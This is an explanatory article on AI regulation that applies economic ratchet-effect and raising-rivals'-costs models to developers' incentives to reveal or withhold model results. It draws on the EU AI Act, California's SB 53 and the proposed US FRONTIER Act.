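# How AI developers respond when regulators revise licensing requirements after seeing their results

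## What does it mean to revise AI licensing requirements after seeing developers' results?

An AI licensing requirement is a condition that a developer must meet before it may train, use or release a model. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licences for the most powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine governance frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS. Since then, legislators have mostly chosen milder rules that require developers to publish safety plans, report on their models and notify an authority. Nobody who writes either kind of rule knows how capable next year's models will be, so the rules need changing as evidence comes in, and much of that evidence comes from the companies that the rules bind. A developer that expects a rule to change in response to its results therefore has a reason to consider what new requirements those results could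 lead to.

### The revision cycle

The process runs in four steps and then starts again.

1. A regulator sets a requirement.
2. A developer builds a model and reports on it.
3. The regulator learns what the model can do and how well the developer controls it.
4. The regulator changes the requirement, and the next model has to meet the new one.

The European Union's AI Act has gone through the first three steps for the largest models. Legislators set a threshold, the level at which a requirement begins to apply, at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion. Developers of models above the threshold have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Over the next year, the European Commission's AI Office collected information from them in what the Commission,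 in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical compliance dialogues. On 29 August 2026, four weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the office sent its first formal requests for information. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluations, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. As of October 2026, the EU had not taken the fourth step, setting a new threshold.

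In the third step, a regulator gets much of the information it wants from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially in dangerous areas. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes tests of whether a model gives meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction or cyber attacks, or can act beyond human control. Developers run these tests and compare the scores with the limits they set in their own safety frameworks. Government institutes in Britain and the United States run further tests by agreement with the companies.

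That arrangement leaves the developer with private information, meaning things it knows about its models that the regulator does not, such as unpublished scores or what a safeguard really cost to build. The developer's knowledge is also incomplete. In the European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, one of the numbered reasons that precede the Act, the legislators accepted that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

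The last term is commitment, a regulator's ability to bind itself in advance to how it will use what it learns. For example, a regulator might promise that nothing a developer discloses this year will add to the developer's duties before next year. The value of such a promise depends on how hard it would be to break, which depends on who can legally change a rule, in which direction, and how fast.

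### Two kinds of result

Regulators may tighten a rule when they find that a model is highly capable. If a model turns out to be much better at hacking than anyone had planned for, a requirement written for weaker models looks too lax, because leaving it unchanged now risks more harm. EU legislators reasoned this way in Recital 111 of the AI Act, where they attributed "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to particularly high capabilities. A recent example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic released to a restricted group in April 2026. According to CSIS, its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own led an otherwise deregulatory White House to consider government review before release. US officials went on to act on several companies' models that year.

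Unusually good safety performance can also lead a regulator to tighten its requirements. Suppose one developer makes its model ten times harder to trick into helping with a weapon. The model is now less dangerous, but the regulator has also learned that a stricter standard is feasible and that at least one firm can afford it. It may then demand that standard of every developer, including the first. Here the regulator has learned about the cost of compliance, rather than about potential harm, as it does from high capability. Developers can also keep good safety performance private more easily than high capability, which they want customers to know about.

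Some legal texts have the second inference built in. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned certain AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems not designed for this purpose if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Under recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that introduced the ban, safeguards are adequate if they align with "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably work. The standard can therefore rise whenever someone builds a better filter, without a vote or a change to the text.

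US states provide less direct evidence of good practice becoming a legal requirement. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already did became law. However, CSIS attributes the similarity between frameworks to the same companies, experts and campaigners helping to draft them, which is quite different from a legislature raising its requirements after seeing one company's results.

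### Who can change which rule

Training compute is popular with legislators because it is easy to count and hard to fake, as Rijo notes, although it is an imperfect measure of capability. Raising a compute threshold loosens the rule because fewer models fall under it.

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. *Article 51* directs the European Commission to amend that threshold, and to add benchmarks, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons, and does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use.

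To change the threshold, the Commission has to adopt a delegated act, which changes details of a law without passing a new one. Article 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, gives the European Parliament and the Council of member governments three months to object. Either body can extend that period by another three months, and either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update because the threshold dates from 2023 and tens of models would soon pass it. The Commission had not committed to one.

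The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission rejects the argument if the developer fails to show this. The lawful way for a company above the threshold to avoid the heavier duties is therefore to show that its model is less dangerous than its size suggests. A company whose model the Commission has designated individually can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

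California's SB 53 sets a higher threshold, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenues above $500 million. New York has adopted the same two figures. No California agency can change them by itself. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions. The Legislature then decides. The department reviews who falls under the law, but not the content of the duties. It must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

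The most detailed revision powers stand in a bill that Congress has not passed. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also start at 10^26 FLOP. It adds two tiers that depend on a company's finances over the preceding three years:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

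A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these figures by regulation but not lower them. The official would review them at least every two years, and any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. This amounts to a commitment that the Under Secretary will not respond to a result, however alarming, by extending the law to smaller developers, which only Congress could do.

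The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, review them at least once a year and update them as necessary, and could tighten them as well as loosen them. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, which could lose its own licence if its methods did not keep pace with the technology. These verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more dangerous model would need stronger safeguards or larger benefits to pass, even if the rules had not changed. A developer covered by the July text would therefore have little to fear from changes to the threshold, but would need to consider how the requirements it must meet could change.

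That text may change. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and that it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. His Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since been reworking it and may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her changes would affect which rules states can revise. The July version would bar states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's law among the targets. The reworked version would displace only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

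### Licences and reporting duties

None of these three regimes is a licence in the ordinary sense, in which an authority examines an applicant and grants or refuses permission.

SB 53 sets reporting requirements but doesn't require any particular level of safety. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, according to the National Law Review. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and each violation can cost up to $1 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Analysts for the California State Assembly described the law as simply requiring developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

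Under the EU regime, developers notify the Commission but do not wait for its approval. The Commission can now intervene afterwards by demanding access to a model, requiring the developer to reduce risks, imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover, or having the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to licensing in form. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without keeping a current disclosure statement on file and paying a fee. But the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill does not provide for an official to approve it. The bill's licences are for the verifiers. However, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for renewable periods of 90 days on a full one. Such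 an order may depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. If used often, this power would become de facto licensing, meaning government control over releases that works like a licence although no law calls it one.

Developers' incentives depend less on whether a system is called licensing than on whether their results affect later requirements. A company that only has to file reports still has something to lose if this year's reports add to its duties next year.

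### When revision loosens the rules

Revisions can also work in developers' favour. In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. These duties are separate from the rules for the largest models. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2027 for systems inside regulated products. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The European Parliament and Council justified the amendment by what they had learned about the cost of compliance, partly from those who bear it. They said that delays to technical standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that consultations had shown a need for further help.

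EU lawmakers also tried to rule out further delays. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that they set fixed dates instead of tying the duties to the publication of standards, so companies should not plan on another extension. There is reason to question this, since the earlier dates were also fixed. The same amendment tightened some rules by introducing the new bans and giving the AI Office inspection powers, and it left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule.

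Regulators could loosen compute thresholds in a similar way. CSIS imagines models at 10^26 FLOP running for months without a serious incident, after which regulators might look only at models at 10^27 FLOP and above. It also imagines efficient small models reaching frontier capability and regulators wanting to extend the requirements to them.

### How developers can respond

A developer that expects regulators to revise requirements after seeing its results can adjust its reporting. It can choose which tests to run, how hard to push a model to show its full ability, and which results to pass on. A law such as SB 53 leaves a good deal of room for this because it prescribes no standard for the disclosures. The developer may also report more, since it has to produce evidence if it wants to rebut a presumption of risk or win relief from a costly duty.

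A developer might also delay a training run or release to stay below a regulatory threshold, or rush a product out before a rule takes effect. The amended AI Act gives companies a reason to rush, because high-risk systems already on the market when the new dates arrive stay outside the Act until their design changes significantly. Legal 500 cautions companies tempted to launch early that a significant redesign later would bring the system under the Act.

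Finally, a developer can change its support for regulation by opposing stricter rules or asking for them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry must slow down. He called for third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observed that much of this had become law in Europe in August 2025, which Amodei did not mention.

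## Why might a developer hold back if good results bring stricter rules?

Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. A person or firm holds back or hides good performance because it would bring stricter demands later. The name comes from the ratchet, a tool that turns only one way. Economists first applied the theory to Soviet factories and later to regulated companies. Some parts of it apply to AI developers better than others.

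### Soviet quotas

Soviet planners gave each enterprise an output target and paid its managers a bonus for beating it. They also tended to base each year's target on the previous year's output. In *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), the American economist Martin Weitzman distinguished two ways managers could exploit this system. Before the planners set a target, a manager had a reason to understate what the factory could produce. After they set it, the manager had a reason to produce less than the factory could, because high output this year would mean higher targets later.

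An AI developer can describe its models to a regulator as weaker than they are. It can also let them perform worse, for example by releasing a cut-down version or by putting little work into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test.

People behave this way outside planned economies too. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) repeats a colleague's anecdote about garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive.

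### How much of a reward is left

In a later paper, *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, Weitzman (1980) calculated how much the ratchet weakens an incentive. Suppose a firm earns a reward b for every unit by which it beats its target, and the planner then raises the next target by a share λ of the overshoot. For an AI regulator, λ is the revision rate, the share of an observed improvement that it builds into the next requirement. An interest rate r measures how much less the firm values money next year than money now.

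Take a firm that produces one extra unit this year and then returns to its usual output. It earns b at once. Next year's target is higher by λ, so the firm loses λb. Because the higher target also shrinks next year's overshoot, the planner undoes part of the increase, and the target in the year after is higher by only λ(1 − λ). The year after that it is higher by λ(1 − λ)², and so on. Discounted at the rate r, all these losses add up to bλ/(λ + r). What remains of the reward is

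b − bλ/(λ + r) = b/(1 + λ/r).

With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, an extra unit that pays 100 now costs the firm 50 next year, 25 the year after, 12.5 in the third year and so on. The discounted losses total about 83, which leaves 17, or one sixth of the reward. The firm keeps working, but only makes efforts that cost it no more than a sixth of what the planner appears to be offering.

The share that survives depends heavily on both numbers:

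| Revision rate λ | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 83% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 9% | 33% | 50% |

Patient developers, such as those that plan to deal with the same regulator for decades, have the most reason to hold back. A developer that expects this year's releases to decide who wins the market cares little about next year's rules, so it has a high r and keeps most of the reward for doing well.

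A longer gap between revisions reduces the incentive to hold back, just as a higher interest rate does. If the planner resets targets every five years and we treat those years as a single period, an annual rate of 10% becomes 61%, and the firm keeps about 55% of the reward instead of 17%. Weitzman judged in 1976 that a Soviet reform meant to fix bonus terms for a whole five-year plan made the problem considerably less acute because of the longer lag. However, the ratchet effect persisted when policy makers lengthened the plan period to five years during perestroika, the reforms of the late 1980s. The encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect* attributes this to managers' bonuses, which still depended mainly on annual output targets. A regulator that rarely revises its formal rules but asks for more in every yearly review would probably get the same result.

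### A licensing example

Weitzman's planner follows a formula that the firm knows in advance. Few AI regulators have such a formula, so a developer has to guess how a regulator will respond to a result. An invented two-period example shows the calculation.

A developer has a model that is much more capable than the regulator believes. The developer can hide this by releasing a weaker version, which costs it 30 in lost sales. If it reveals the full capability, the regulator will introduce a rule that costs the developer 50 in the next period. The developer's discount factor is 0.9, so it counts a cost of 1 in the next period as 0.9 today.

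| Developer's choice | Cost now | Later cost, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Reveal, and the regulator reacts | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Reveal, and the regulator has promised not to react | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the regulator is free to react, the developer conceals its good results, because the discounted cost of the new rule (45) exceeds the gain from revealing them (30). It would reveal them if the new rule cost less than about 33, or if the developer's discount factor were below 0.6. If it isn't sure that the regulator will act, it still conceals them as long as it puts the probability above two thirds.

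Now suppose the regulator binds itself not to tighten the rule in response to what the developer reveals. Concealing the model still costs the developer 30 and revealing it costs nothing, so the developer reveals it. The regulator gives up little, because it would not have had a stricter rule in the next period if the developer had concealed the model either. It also learns what the model can do, and the developer saves 30.

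The promise is hard to keep, though, because once the regulator has seen that a model is dangerous, it would prefer to act. A developer that foresees this will not believe the promise and will conceal the result. If the danger is severe enough, the regulator would also be wrong to keep its promise. And if some developers would have revealed their models anyway, for instance because concealment would cost them more than 45 in sales, the promise gives up a stricter rule that the regulator could have applied to them without losing the information.

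A regulator might also suspect that some weak results come from strong models, and give every developer that reports weak results a medium rule costing 20. Concealment would then cost the developer 30 plus the medium rule's discounted cost of 18, or 48 in total, so the developer would reveal its model's strength. But if capable developers reveal, weak results come only from weak models, and the regulator no longer has a reason for the medium rule. Without that rule, the developer is again better off concealing. Predicting the outcome therefore requires working out the developer's choice and the regulator's beliefs together.

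### When the regulator decides later

Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole were the first to do so, in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983; journal version 1985). They objected that earlier work, including Weitzman's, assumed the planner commits to a revision procedure in advance, which real planners usually don't do.

In their model, a planner deals with a firm that is either highly productive or less productive, and only the firm knows which. The planner offers a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of output. After seeing how much the firm produces, it updates its estimate of the firm's productivity and makes a new offer for the second and last period. Payments have a social cost, for example because the taxes that fund them distort the economy, so the planner wants to pay no more than it must.

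If the planner is sure the firm is productive, it sets the fixed sum so low that the firm makes no profit. If the planner thinks the firm may be less productive, it has to offer terms that a less productive firm would accept, and a productive firm makes a profit on those terms. A productive firm can therefore gain in the second period by copying a less productive one in the first. A less productive firm will make no profit in the second period whatever the planner believes, so it produces what suits it best at the time.

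Everything then depends on whether copying costs the productive firm more today than the discounted profit it would gain tomorrow:

- When copying is cheap, the productive firm always copies. Economists call this pooling, and the planner learns nothing.
- When copying is expensive, the productive firm reveals itself. This is separation, and the planner learns the truth.
- In between, the productive firm copies some of the time. Low output then leaves the planner with a suspicion, which makes its next offer less generous, just to the point where the firm gains as much from revealing itself as from copying.

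This last outcome resolves the circular reasoning in the licensing example. Some capable developers hide their capability and others do not, and the regulator is partly suspicious of weak results.

Freixas and colleagues consider a case where a firm's costs rise with the square of its output. If the bonus is the same in both periods, a firm that acts as if it were half as productive as it is loses half as much in the first period as it gains in the second, before discounting. If it acts as if it were only 10% less productive, the loss is a tenth of the gain. Hiding a difference in productivity is therefore more attractive when the difference is small.

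The planner usually does best by paying a higher bonus in the first period than it would if there were no second one, because the firm then loses more by holding back. The ratchet effect therefore raises the bonus even when nobody hides anything, and an observer who looked only for concealment would miss it.

### Small differences are the hardest to reveal

The capabilities of AI models, and developers' costs of making them safe, vary by degrees rather than falling into two types. The French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modeled this kind of variation by letting a firm's efficiency take any value within a range. In their model, a regulator pays the firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees what the project cost, but cannot tell whether a low cost came from natural efficiency or hard work. Laffont and Tirole also assume that the regulator cannot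 commit to ignoring what it learns. The simplest reason they give is that the current administration cannot bind future ones.

Their Proposition 1 is that no first-period payment scheme can lead every firm to reveal exactly how efficient it is. The proof starts by supposing that every firm does. The regulator then leaves none of them any profit in the second period. Now suppose one firm imitates another that is less efficient by a small amount d.

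In the first period, the firm was already making its most profitable choice. Profit changes little near its maximum, so a small step of size d away from that choice reduces profit only by an amount proportional to d², a second-order loss. In the second period, the regulator believes the firm is slightly less efficient than it is and sets its terms accordingly. The firm can meet those terms with a little less effort than the regulator expects, and it keeps the difference. In an earlier version of the paper, Laffont and Tirole (1985) show that this gain equals d, a first-order amount.

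With the constants in the first-period loss set to one, a discount factor of 0.9 and d equal to 0.01, imitation adds 0.0001 to the firm's loss today and gains it 0.009 tomorrow, 90 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as d shrinks. The firm therefore imitates its neighbour, which contradicts the assumption that every firm reveals itself.

The regulator cannot keep efficient firms honest simply by paying them extra in the first period. Any payment large enough to do so would also lead a slightly less efficient firm to imitate them, collect the payment, and quit before the tougher terms arrived. The complete proof consists of expressing both temptations as inequalities and showing that they contradict each other.

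Some pooling, where firms of different efficiency produce the same results, is therefore unavoidable. When the regulator is only slightly uncertain about a firm's efficiency, its best scheme involves a lot of pooling. This makes it harder to distinguish between leading AI companies, whose models are often close in ability.

Laffont and Tirole also solve the case in which the regulator can commit. Its best plan is to offer the same scheme in both periods, without using in the second what it learned in the first, and this removes the ratchet effect. The result matches the licensing example but comes from a much richer model. Commitment is the best available policy there, even though the regulator would like to change the terms once it has the information.

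### Long relationships

AI regulation has no fixed end, unlike a two-period model, where nobody has a reason to hide anything after the last round. *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2020) studies a relationship that can go on forever, between an employer and a worker whose costs are either low or high. In each period the employer offers one or more contracts, and the worker accepts one or leaves for good.

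If the employer and worker are not very patient, the employer can find out the worker's costs within a limited number of periods. This becomes impossible if they are patient enough, because a low-cost worker who passes for a high-cost one gains in every future period and would stop only for a very generous contract. A high-cost worker would sign that contract too, collect the pay and quit, a strategy that Gerardi and Maestri call "take the money and run".

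When both parties are very patient, only two outcomes are possible. If the employer thinks low-cost workers are rare, it offers the same undemanding contract forever and never learns anything. If it thinks they are common, it offers terms that only a low-cost worker can accept, and a high-cost worker leaves immediately. The employer's choice depends on how likely it thinks a low-cost worker is and how much each type is worth to it. For example, an employer that would earn 40 per period from a high-cost worker and 100 from a low-cost one would offer the stricter terms if it thought the chance of a low-cost worker was above 40%.

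If the model is applied to licensing, the low-cost worker corresponds to a developer that can meet safety standards cheaply. A regulator would either keep a lenient standard and never learn which developers could meet a stricter one, or set a strict standard at the start and lose the developers that cannot meet it. Starting with a lenient standard and tightening it as evidence comes in fails because able developers expect the tightening and hold back.

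Patience in this model also depends on the length of a period. Nearly everyone cares about next month almost as much as this month, so both sides count as patient when revisions are very frequent. A regulator that reacts faster may learn less, as in Weitzman's formula.

The result is less bleak if a worker who refuses every contract can come back later. Gerardi and Maestri find that a patient employer can then do nearly as well as one that can commit, although many other outcomes are possible. Companies that withdraw a product from a market can usually return, so this version is closer to AI licensing than the version where refusal is final.

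### When nobody knows what the technology can do

All of these models assume that the firm knows its own ability from the start, but AI developers often don't, as EU legislators recognised. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* (Bhaskar, 2014) shows that a developer can have reason to hold back even if it has no private knowledge of its ability.

In one model, an employer and a worker are equally unsure how hard a job is, for instance because the firm has just installed new machines. The employer sees the result but not how hard the worker tried. If the worker secretly slacks and the result is poor, the employer concludes that the job is difficult and offers better terms next time. The worker knows that the poor result came partly from low effort, and so gains private information by slacking.

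Capability evaluations can work the same way. Suppose that neither the developer nor the regulator knows whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer puts little effort into eliciting this capability and the model scores low, a regulator that assumes a full effort will conclude that the model is weak. The developer has avoided finding out what the model can do, rather than hidden a capability it knew of, but it knows better than the regulator how little the score means.

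An employer could respond by paying more for good results. But in Bhaskar's main model, pay that rises steeply enough with results to prevent slacking makes overworking profitable. The worker can earn a lot today, then leave if the employer decides the job is easy and demands more. The employer therefore cannot induce any moderate level of effort in the first period.

That finding depends on the worker earning only just enough to stay, and a leading AI company with a profitable product is not in that position. Bhaskar also examines workers who earn more because the employer cannot cut their pay below a floor. Moderate effort then becomes possible again, and in some cases the prospect of a second period makes the worker try harder. This change weakens the claim about moderate effort more than the argument about elicitation. A long-term contract that binds both sides also solves the problem.

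### How well do these models fit AI licensing?

The models assume that companies respond to rules they expect as well as to existing rules. Some evidence from AI supports this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research on companies, found many papers indicating that anticipating regulation can change behaviour before enforcement begins. This finding doesn't show whether companies disclose less or more as a result.

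The largest difference between the theory and AI licensing is that an AI regulator rarely pays the developer. In the theory, the regulator or employer pays the firm, and the ratchet takes back some of that payment. AI developers earn their revenue from customers, and the regulator mainly controls their compliance costs. It therefore cannot offer a higher bonus so that firms lose more by concealing their ability, as the planner does in Freixas and colleagues' model. But there is also no payment for a less able firm to collect before quitting, so one half of Laffont and Tirole's proof has no direct counterpart.

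Even when no payment is involved, developers have a reason to hide results if a lower risk assessment means fewer duties. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists the likely responses: companies minimise their formal exposure instead of their actual impact, move functions to other organisations or countries, and replace regulated practices with less visible ones. This argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of what AI companies have done.

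The cost of concealment will vary a great deal. Customers pay for capability, so holding back a strong general model could cost a developer far more than the 30 in the example. But a company gives up almost nothing if it sells a programming model at full strength and tests its hacking ability only lightly. A developer also loses little by keeping good safety performance quiet. The theory therefore fits best where a developer has found an inexpensive way to make models safer and the law requires state-of-the-art safety measures, as in the EU's new ban on generating non-consensual intimate images. If regulators applied such a standard strictly, the revision rate would be close to 1.

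Laffont and Tirole's argument depends on terms that change with every small difference between firms, but a compute threshold is a single cutoff. A developer just above 10^25 FLOP gains a lot by getting under it, while one far above gains nothing by looking slightly smaller. Models would therefore probably cluster just below the threshold, rather than every developer concealing a little. Case-by-case judgements, such as those independent verifiers would make under the FRONTIER Act, fit the theory better because each developer's terms could depend on its own results.

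These models also have only one regulator. A developer that publishes a transparency report under California's law also informs authorities in Brussels and Washington, and a promise by one authority does not bind the others. This makes commitment harder in practice than in the models, even for a regulator that intends to keep its word.

Competition is the best reason to doubt that developers will hold back much. Laffont and Tirole contrast their firm with the worker in Bengt Holmström's model, who tries to prove that he is efficient because a competitive market pays for past performance. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found in laboratory experiments that competition in the labour market nearly eliminated the effect. AI companies compete intensely for customers, investors and staff. However, a worker whose employer raises the quota can take a job elsewhere,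 while a developer cannot serve European customers under another regulator's rules. Competition between developers gives them more to lose by concealing good results, but it does not make the rule that follows disclosure less burdensome.

Developers might even restrain one another. Bhaskar cites workplace studies in which groups of workers kept output low and punished anyone who exceeded the norm. If one developer's good result leads to a stricter standard for the whole industry, the others have a similar reason to discourage such results.

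Most economic models of AI don't cover this problem. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the regulator sets a minimum safety standard before the companies develop and adapt the technology. Well-placed standards can leave all of them better off, because each can rely on the others to comply. But the regulator never revises the standard, so the companies have no reason to hold back to avoid a stricter one.

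*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) models a regulator that chooses the best market rules again after each new release. A developer can profit from releasing a model that nobody adopts, because its availability changes which rules the regulator prefers. Developers can therefore mislead a regulator that reacts to what they show it, through deliberate releases as well as concealment. Giving the regulator the power to ban a single technology can make such manipulation more common. Never revising the rules would not solve the problem, because the old rules were no longer the best ones after 43% to 53% of releases.

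## When does a developer gain by revealing more or by asking for stricter rules?

A stricter rule can leave a company better off if it hurts competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It works against the ratchet effect, because a developer that expects to gain from a stricter standard has no reason to hide the results that would lead to one, and may even have a reason to produce them.

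### Innovating to tighten the standard

Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, combined the two incentives in a model of environmental regulation with four periods:

1. The regulator announces a standard for the whole industry, such as a 10% cut in emissions per gallon of petrol.
2. Each firm decides how much to spend on technology that makes the standard cheaper to meet.
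3. The regulator looks at the technology and resets the standard at the level that is now best for society.
4. The firms compete for customers under the final standard.

Nobody in this model has private information, but a firm can still avoid a strict standard by not inventing the technology that would make compliance affordable. An AI developer would do the equivalent by neglecting safety research rather than hiding its results.

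Innovation lowers a firm's compliance costs, but the firm must pay for it and competitors may copy it. Innovation also leads the regulator to tighten the standard, which raises costs for both the innovator and its competitors. The innovator gains from the tighter standard if it profits more from its competitors' higher costs than it loses from its own.

For two firms that choose how much to produce and face a simple linear demand, Puller gives each firm's profit as (a − 2c + k)²/9b. Here c is the firm's own cost per unit, k is its competitor's, and a and b describe demand. The firm's own cost counts double, so a stricter standard pays only if it raises the competitor's cost by more than twice as much. In an invented example with a = 100, b = 1 and no costs at the start, profit changes like this:

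| Rise in own cost | Rise in competitor's cost | Own profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,111 |
| 5 | 5 | 1,003 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,111 |
| 5 | 15 | 1,225 |

The regulator's responsiveness multiplies both effects equally, so a higher revision rate makes a firm with a large cost advantage innovate more and a firm without one innovate less.

### When each incentive wins

Puller calculated outcomes for particular values rather than proving a general result, and he cautions that the outcomes are sensitive to those values. A monopolist has no competitors to burden, so it does not innovate at all if the regulator cannot commit to its standard. Society then gets 83% of the greatest possible gain from regulation, compared with 98% if the regulator can commit. With two identical firms, society gets 99% without commitment and 100% with it. Neither firm can safely avoid innovating, because the other could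 then innovate and raise its rival's costs.

Easy copying removes this protection. When 40% of each firm's innovation spills over to the other, both innovate half as much as they would with no spillover, and at 80% they stop innovating.

Puller also varies the gap between the two firms' compliance costs. If the gap is small, the low-cost firm has little reason to innovate further, because the regulator relaxes the standard to keep the market competitive. If the gap is larger, the low-cost firm innovates heavily and the regulator sets a standard so strict that the weaker firm leaves the market. Consumers gain and pollution falls. If the gap is very large, the regulator does best not to regulate at all. For some mid-sized gaps, the low-cost firm innovates more than it would if the regulator had committed to a standard. Commitment was the best policy in Laffont and Tirole's model of a single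 firm, but it can reduce innovation when firms compete.

Both incentives reverse if the regulator taxes emissions instead. The regulator then cuts the tax when technology becomes cheaper, which rewards the innovator but also helps its competitors.

### Refrigerators, refrigerants and petrol

Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. Chrysler favoured a higher fuel-economy standard in the 1980s, after it had given up much of its large-car business, while GM and Ford generally opposed it. DuPont spent more than $400 million on replacements for CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and supported international limits on them while its smaller competitors lagged far behind. These cases fit the theory but don't prove the companies' motives. Puller takes the account of DuPont's reasons from analysts and a UN official and leaves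 statistical tests to later research.

Companies have also been accused of the opposite, holding back technology to discourage regulation. California adopted requirements for zero-emission cars in 1990, then rolled back the schedule several times because few such cars were commercially feasible. Advocates of electric vehicles accused carmakers of suppressing fuel-cell technology for this purpose.

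The oil company Unocal gained by revealing its research but not its patent application. In June 1991 it showed California's air regulator that refiners could cheaply alter petrol to reduce emissions. Five months later, the regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with the pending patent. Unocal announced the patent in January 1995, about a year and a half before the standard took effect. Courts ruled that the company could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

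An AI developer could use a similar strategy without a patent. Where the law requires state-of-the-art safeguards, as the EU's ban on generating non-consensual intimate images does, a company with an unusually good filter could publish the filter's success rate but keep the method secret. Competitors would then face a higher standard without the technology to meet it cheaply.

Other features of AI fit Puller's model less well. The firms in his model face costs that grow with output, like the cost of running a safety filter on every query. But audits and reports cost roughly the same however much a company sells. If they cost $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. Such fixed costs deter small entrants more than they weaken large competitors.

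Puller's analysis is also relevant to the antitrust waiver that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants for cooperation on safety. Firms can use a joint research venture to suppress innovation if all their research goes through it, but if members can also do their own research, each still has a reason to get ahead of the others. An agreement to share safety findings is therefore less worrying than one that stops members from going further on their own.

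### Whose word can a regulator trust?

Puller's regulator can see what each firm has achieved, but AI regulators often have to rely on what companies tell them. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, study a regulator that must approve or refuse a new technology on the advice of interested firms. The incumbent already profits from the existing technology, while the entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves the new one. If the new technology is approved, the firm with the best product takes the whole market. The firms know how good every product would be, but the regulator knows only the odds. The regulator also suffers an extra loss if the winning product is bad enough to cause harm.

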